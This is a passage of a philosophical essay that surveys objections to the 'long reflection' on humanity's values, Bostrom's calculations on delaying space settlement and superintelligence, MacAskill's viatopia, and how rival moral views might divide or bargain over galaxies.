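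He also doubts that people could end the reflection once they had begun it. They would get used to a static world of discussion, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever. Suppose 200 countries each have a veto, and each has a 95% chance of agreeing to end it. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them agree is about 1 in 28,500. A majority vote would solve this problem, but it would make it easier to end the reflection too early.

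Ord's proposal is narrower than the one Hanson attacks. Ord wants people to be confident about the broad shape of their aims before each bold step that might lock in much of the future. He would prefer minimal binding international rules to a single world state. Bentham's Bulldog reports in *For A Deep Reflection* that Ord has said he never meant the long reflection as a very exact proposal. Hanson allows that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time, so his objection applies much less to a temporary ban on settling other star systems than to a general freeze. But under such a ban, people's values would continue to drift for reasons unrelated to reflection.

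### Stocker's objection to the order of the phases

Felix Stocker argues in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* that people can't become safe without first making some of the choices they are supposed to postpone. Ending the risk of nuclear war might require a global government, or one country with a monopoly on nuclear weapons, and whether to create either is the sort of question the reflection is meant to answer. Another is whether to make people more intelligent, which MacAskill thinks might happen before the reflection begins.

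People would also have to keep the reflection going. Ten thousand years is about 500 generations, and Stocker doubts that so many would give up their own interests for distant strangers. Longer lives might help, since more of the participants would live to see the reflection end, but radical life extension is one of the things the reflection is meant to consider. If the first country to explore the galaxy could keep what it found, every country would be tempted to start early. Each country would also gain less by keeping the agreement as it came to expect the others to break it. Stocker thinks only authoritarian institutions could prevent this.

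Even if a period of reflection lasted, it might be biased in favour of whatever had made it possible. Stocker imagines people who reach such a period by creating and then destroying trillions of conscious AI systems. Their philosophers might fail to condemn this, as Aristotle failed to condemn slavery.

Stocker thinks the best answer to his worries about stability is that the reflection might be quick. On one estimate, all human thought so far amounts to about 10³⁶ operations, and a planet-sized computer could perform 10⁴² a second. It could repeat all that thinking a million times every second, which would leave rivals little time to break away. But people would have to build the computer first, and they might make an irreversible mistake before they finished. The computer would also help only if philosophers are held back mainly by a lack of computing power, which Stocker finds less plausible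 than the same claim about mathematicians.

Another answer is that some choices are easier to reverse than others. Countries can amend a treaty that limits nuclear weapons, but they can't recall ships that left for other stars a thousand years ago. If people took the more reversible route to safety wherever they had one, they would still have most of the important questions left to decide. But Stocker is right that the phases would overlap, and his objection is hardest to answer if people have to redesign themselves before they start.

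### Larks on thinking without consequences

The pseudonymous writer Larks worries that the long reflection would make people worse at thinking. A tribe with false beliefs about hunting goes hungry, and a firm that misunderstands its customers loses money. If people gave up expansion and competition, ideas might spread because they were fun to believe, or because believers punished anyone who doubted them. Larks also expects politics to get worse if economic growth stops, because people could then gain only at one another's expense and would use moral arguments to do so.

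Larks acknowledges that MacAskill and Ord didn't clearly propose to stop growth. War and commerce are also poor tests of morality, since a slave-owning empire can win its wars and make a profit. Larks replies that dealing with the physical world teaches people to follow an argument and accept criticism, and that these habits carry over to ethics. That may well be true, but it is a reason to keep scientists and engineers working during the reflection, which the proposal allows.

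In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill suggests that migration could provide some of the missing feedback, because if people move to a society, that is some evidence that it is better for them. Larks points out that a pleasant society whose members have no children might forever attract migrants from a slightly less pleasant society that does raise children. Migration would make the first society look better, even though it couldn't exist without the second.

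Larks would prefer people to reflect while they settle other galaxies. An example in *The Long (Self-)Correction* shows how this could go wrong. People send out self-replicating probes that turn the universe into hedonium, a substance designed for pleasure. The probes convert people's bodies too, so they can't realise that this wasn't what they wanted. Larks can draw some support from another point in the same discussion. People often discover their mistakes through others, so neither one person alone in a room nor a few hundred like-minded people would be likely to find the ultimate theory of ethics.

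### Assadi on a future that nobody chooses

If people postpone a decision, competition might determine the outcome before they decide. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, calls this an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. He gives the example of farming, which spread to nearly everyone over thousands of years even though early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers. Farmers got more food from the same area of land, so their populations grew and they tended to win fights over territory.

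The same thing could happen to minds that run on computers. If they could copy and modify themselves, the ones that worked hardest might displace the rest. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from Nick Bostrom, they might stop being conscious because consciousness didn't help them compete. In space, settlers who used all their resources to claim more territory could outgrow settlers who spent some on art. By the time anyone held a long reflection, competition might already have selected the values of the people reflecting.

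Assadi thinks that three things could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong cooperation among many governments, or a defensive advantage so strong that each territory could ignore its rivals. If a world government has a 50% chance of arising, strong cooperation has a 50% chance if it doesn't, and a strong defensive advantage has a 50% chance if neither does, then the chance of an evolutionary future is at least 12.5%. Getting that figure below 1% would require a chance of about 80% at each stage.

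Cooperation without a government can work. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered spots. They drew lots for the spots, moved along by one each day, and policed the system themselves. Countries have also cooperated to restrict the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But a fisher can see who is in the wrong spot, whereas people in one star system would learn what people in another had done only years later.

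Assadi doesn't claim that an evolutionary future would be bad, and he warns that trying to prevent one might fail or create new dangers. His argument counts most against the idea that waiting leaves everything as it is. Even people who want to postpone nearly every decision may have to agree on some limits to competition early.

### What waiting costs people who don't yet exist

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many potential lives are lost if people delay settling space. The Virgo Supercluster, a huge group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion people, more than ten trillion potential lives would be lost with every second of delay.

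Bostrom concludes that utilitarians should care far more about safety than speed, even though delay loses part of the future. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay loses only a small fraction of that future, while extinction loses all of it. If people could use the galaxies for a billion years, waiting ten million years would lose about 1% of the total. This agrees with Bostrom's claim that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

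On the same assumptions, ten thousand years of reflection would lose one part in 100,000 of the future's potential value. The delay would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of an excellent future by slightly more than 0.001 percentage points. Bostrom counts anything that permanently and drastically limits humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe, so his argument can support waiting to avoid a permanent moral mistake as well as extinction.

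But the argument can also count against waiting. If the reflection raised the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, the expected loss from that added risk would be a hundred times the loss from the delay. A utilitarian should therefore worry much more about how safe the reflection is than about how long it lasts.

All this assumes that adding happy people to the world is good. Pummer would accept that, but Narveson would say that people who never exist lose nothing. How much is lost by waiting therefore depends partly on one of the questions people would be waiting to answer.

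### People who would die while waiting

Narveson's side has a different reason to be impatient, which is that existing people are dying. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts 170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year. He asks when people should launch superintelligent AI if only the interests of those now alive matter, and compares launching it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal.

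Suppose that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would either kill everyone or provide medicine that keeps death rates as low as those of healthy 20-year-olds. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it now gives people longer lives on average than never launching it when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true as long as *x* is below about 97%. If the medicine would add only 20 years, the limit falls to 33%.

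People can also launch superintelligence later, after more work on safety. The table shows some results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on how long to wait to maximise life expectancy.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

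In the middle row, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19%. Another year of work would then lower the risk by about 1.9 percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die during that year, and about four-fifths of them would have survived a launch and received the new medicine, so the gain and the loss from waiting are about equal.

The results depend on how people value the future. Someone who cares 3% less about each successive year, and who faces a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, should wait 29 years instead of launching at once. Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. In many of his scenarios, the best policy is to develop the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before using it widely. The old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from speed than people with long and comfortable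 lives ahead of them.

Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position Häggström finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Another critic said that only a small and probably malevolent group would accept a deal that killed 97% of people to extend the lives of the rest. Bostrom answered that the 97% figure marks where life expectancy stops rising, and that he never meant it as an acceptable risk. He also doesn't claim that only existing people matter. His calculations leave out how much people care about their children and about whether the world goes on.

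The calculations also omit the risk that people survive but make a permanent moral mistake, so they can't show how long to reflect on values. They do show that delaying medicine harms existing people much more than delaying the settlement of other galaxies. In MacAskill's version of the long reflection, people already have very advanced technology, which they could use to stop ageing before they began reflecting. Bostrom notes that people would lose less by waiting if they lived longer. If they knew that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years for superintelligence would carry less risk of death than waiting ten years does now.

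Stocker could object that this settles the question of life extension in advance. But postponing life extension is also a choice, and people who died in the meantime could never reverse that choice.

### A shorter reflection

Bentham's Bulldog defends what some people now call a deep reflection. Once AI systems can do most intellectual work, they might help people make more progress in a few years than humans alone could make in a thousand. A delay of a few years would lead to far fewer deaths than a delay of a thousand years, and rivals would have less time to break the agreement.

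The essay's main argument is that every past society that thought it had avoided serious moral error was wrong, so we should expect to be wrong too. If people had settled the galaxy a few hundred years ago, they might have taken slavery with them. Sixty years ago they would have taken segregation, and today they might take factory farming.

Bentham's Bulldog adds that anyone who sees no benefit in reflecting more should want to reflect less, because the present amount is unlikely to be exactly right. This is less convincing, because someone might think that the first few years of reflection are very valuable and that the benefits then shrink until they no longer justify the delay. A commenter on the essay takes roughly that view, worrying that people might die out while reflecting and that errors accumulate in long chains of reasoning that nobody tests against the world.

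The shorter version also relies more on AI systems that can do philosophy well. Over thousands of years, people might notice that they had followed bad advice, but in a few years they might have to trust conclusions they had barely had time to understand.

### Viatopia

In 2026 MacAskill proposed a more general aim, which he calls viatopia. A society in this condition is well placed to reach something close to the best future, even if it doesn't know what that future would look like. Similarly, travellers lost in the wilderness may not know where they should end up, but they can still see that climbing to higher ground would help. The long reflection is one possible form of viatopia.

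MacAskill contrasts this with utopianism, which chooses a final destination, and with a policy of fixing the most urgent problems one at a time. He thinks past utopias usually look terrible to later generations. But solving problems one by one gives no guidance when people must choose between goals, such as developing AI quickly to cure diseases or slowly to gain wisdom and security.

MacAskill borrows John Rawls's idea of primary goods, the things that rational people want whatever else they want, to describe what a viatopia would contain. A society's equivalents might include wealth, scientific knowledge, a low risk of catastrophe, and the ability to avoid war. He would add ways to keep many futures possible and to help better arguments win. He regards the list as provisional.

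This approach works well when people have different goals but need the same things to reach them. A hedonist and someone who values art can both support peace and better science. It works less well when people disagree about whether society should keep advancing. Gloor discusses views on which preventing suffering matters most. People who hold these views may see a rich society able to settle the galaxy as a danger, and they would agree to the list only if it included strong protection against the worst futures.

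One commenter asked when aiming for viatopia would mean doing anything different from ordinary problem-solving, since both would pursue much the same goods. The commenter also suggested that markets, with taxes and laws to correct their failures, might be the best route to viatopia. Ord replied that even a perfectly efficient market could leave one person very well off and eight billion in misery. A good outcome would therefore depend heavily on redistribution, and people would still need to decide who gets what.

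### Dividing resources among moral views

In one of the interviews, MacAskill describes a way to divide resources that requires no agreement about value. With ten billion people alive and perhaps ten trillion galaxies, each person could have about a thousand galaxies and trade them afterwards. Alternatively, part of civilisation could pursue art and ordinary flourishing while another part pursued pure bliss.

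Dividing resources widely has an advantage if there is a correct moral view that few people would reach. Suppose one person in a thousand would reach it. If ten people chosen at random controlled everything, there would be only about a 1% chance that any of them would get it right. If ten billion people shared control, about ten million of them would. But MacAskill points out that most owners might still miss the answer, and he isn't sure that dividing resources widely would be the best arrangement.

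Dividing up the galaxies would satisfy only people who mainly care about what happens in their own share. If Street's coherent Caligula received a thousand galaxies, he would fill them with torture, and pleasant galaxies elsewhere would not help his victims. To prevent this, people would have to agree on some prohibitions before the division, which means settling at least part of the moral dispute.

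### A bargain between Narveson and Pummer

Trade can give people more of what they value than division alone. In their essay for Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine most people want a good version of ordinary life in the Milky Way, while total utilitarians settle all the other galaxies. Both groups could get nearly everything they want.

A similar bargain could resolve some of the dispute over uninhabited planets. Suppose people can reach the Milky Way and 999 other galaxies, and Narveson's and Pummer's followers have equal claims to each. Narveson's followers care about existing people, who would rather stay close to home. They value the whole Milky Way at 90 and the other galaxies at 10 in total. Pummer's followers want as many happy people as possible, and value each galaxy at 0.1.

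| Arrangement | Value to Narveson's followers | Value to Pummer's followers |
|---|---|---|
| Each group takes half of every galaxy | 50 | 50 |
| Narveson's followers take the Milky Way and Pummer's take the rest | 90 | 99.9 |

The bargain is possible without either group changing its mind, because Narveson's followers are neutral about distant happy people and so have little reason to keep those galaxies empty.

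An agreement would be harder to reach if both groups wanted every galaxy. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of two people who both value worship but believe in different gods. Their views look similar, but either could bargain more easily with an environmentalist, who wants something else.

People with competing aims may still find a use of resources that serves both. Some philosophers think an extra life improves the world only if its wellbeing is above a critical level, and makes the world worse if its wellbeing is below that level. Suppose the critical level is 10, and a planet can support either a billion people at level 5 or 400 million at level 11. A total utilitarian values the first option at 5 billion and the second at 4.4 billion. On the critical-level view, the first is worth minus 5 billion and the second 0.4 billion. The utilitarian could accept the smaller population,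 giving up 12% of the value, in return for a concession elsewhere, and the other side would avoid what it considers a disaster.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think the timing of such bargains could matter a great deal. Many people now want things that use few resources, such as health and comfort, and might gladly give up distant galaxies in exchange. If they became extremely rich, they would already have those things and might want the galaxies too. This is a reason to bargain early. But people who trade away their share before reflecting may later discover that they gave up what mattered most to them.

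### The danger of threats

People who can bargain can also threaten each other. In an example from Forethought, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice threatens to mistreat a great many animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. If he refuses, the animals may suffer. If he agrees, she uses the resources for things he considers worthless. Either way, he would have preferred a world without Alice.

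On some moral views, even a few threats that people carried out could ruin the future. Suppose that 99% of resources go to good uses and 1% to carrying out threats. If a unit of resources can do 100 times as much harm as good, the harm slightly outweighs the good. A person who thinks that suffering counts for much more than happiness therefore has reason to fear a world of free bargaining, even if most of its bargains are excellent.

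Threats may also shift resources away from people with better values, who might be less willing to make them. A legal system could try to ban threats, and superintelligent AI might make contracts easier to enforce. But MacAskill and Moorhouse think some groups might not accept such a system, and they doubt it would last. People who gain from making threats have a reason to vote against it.
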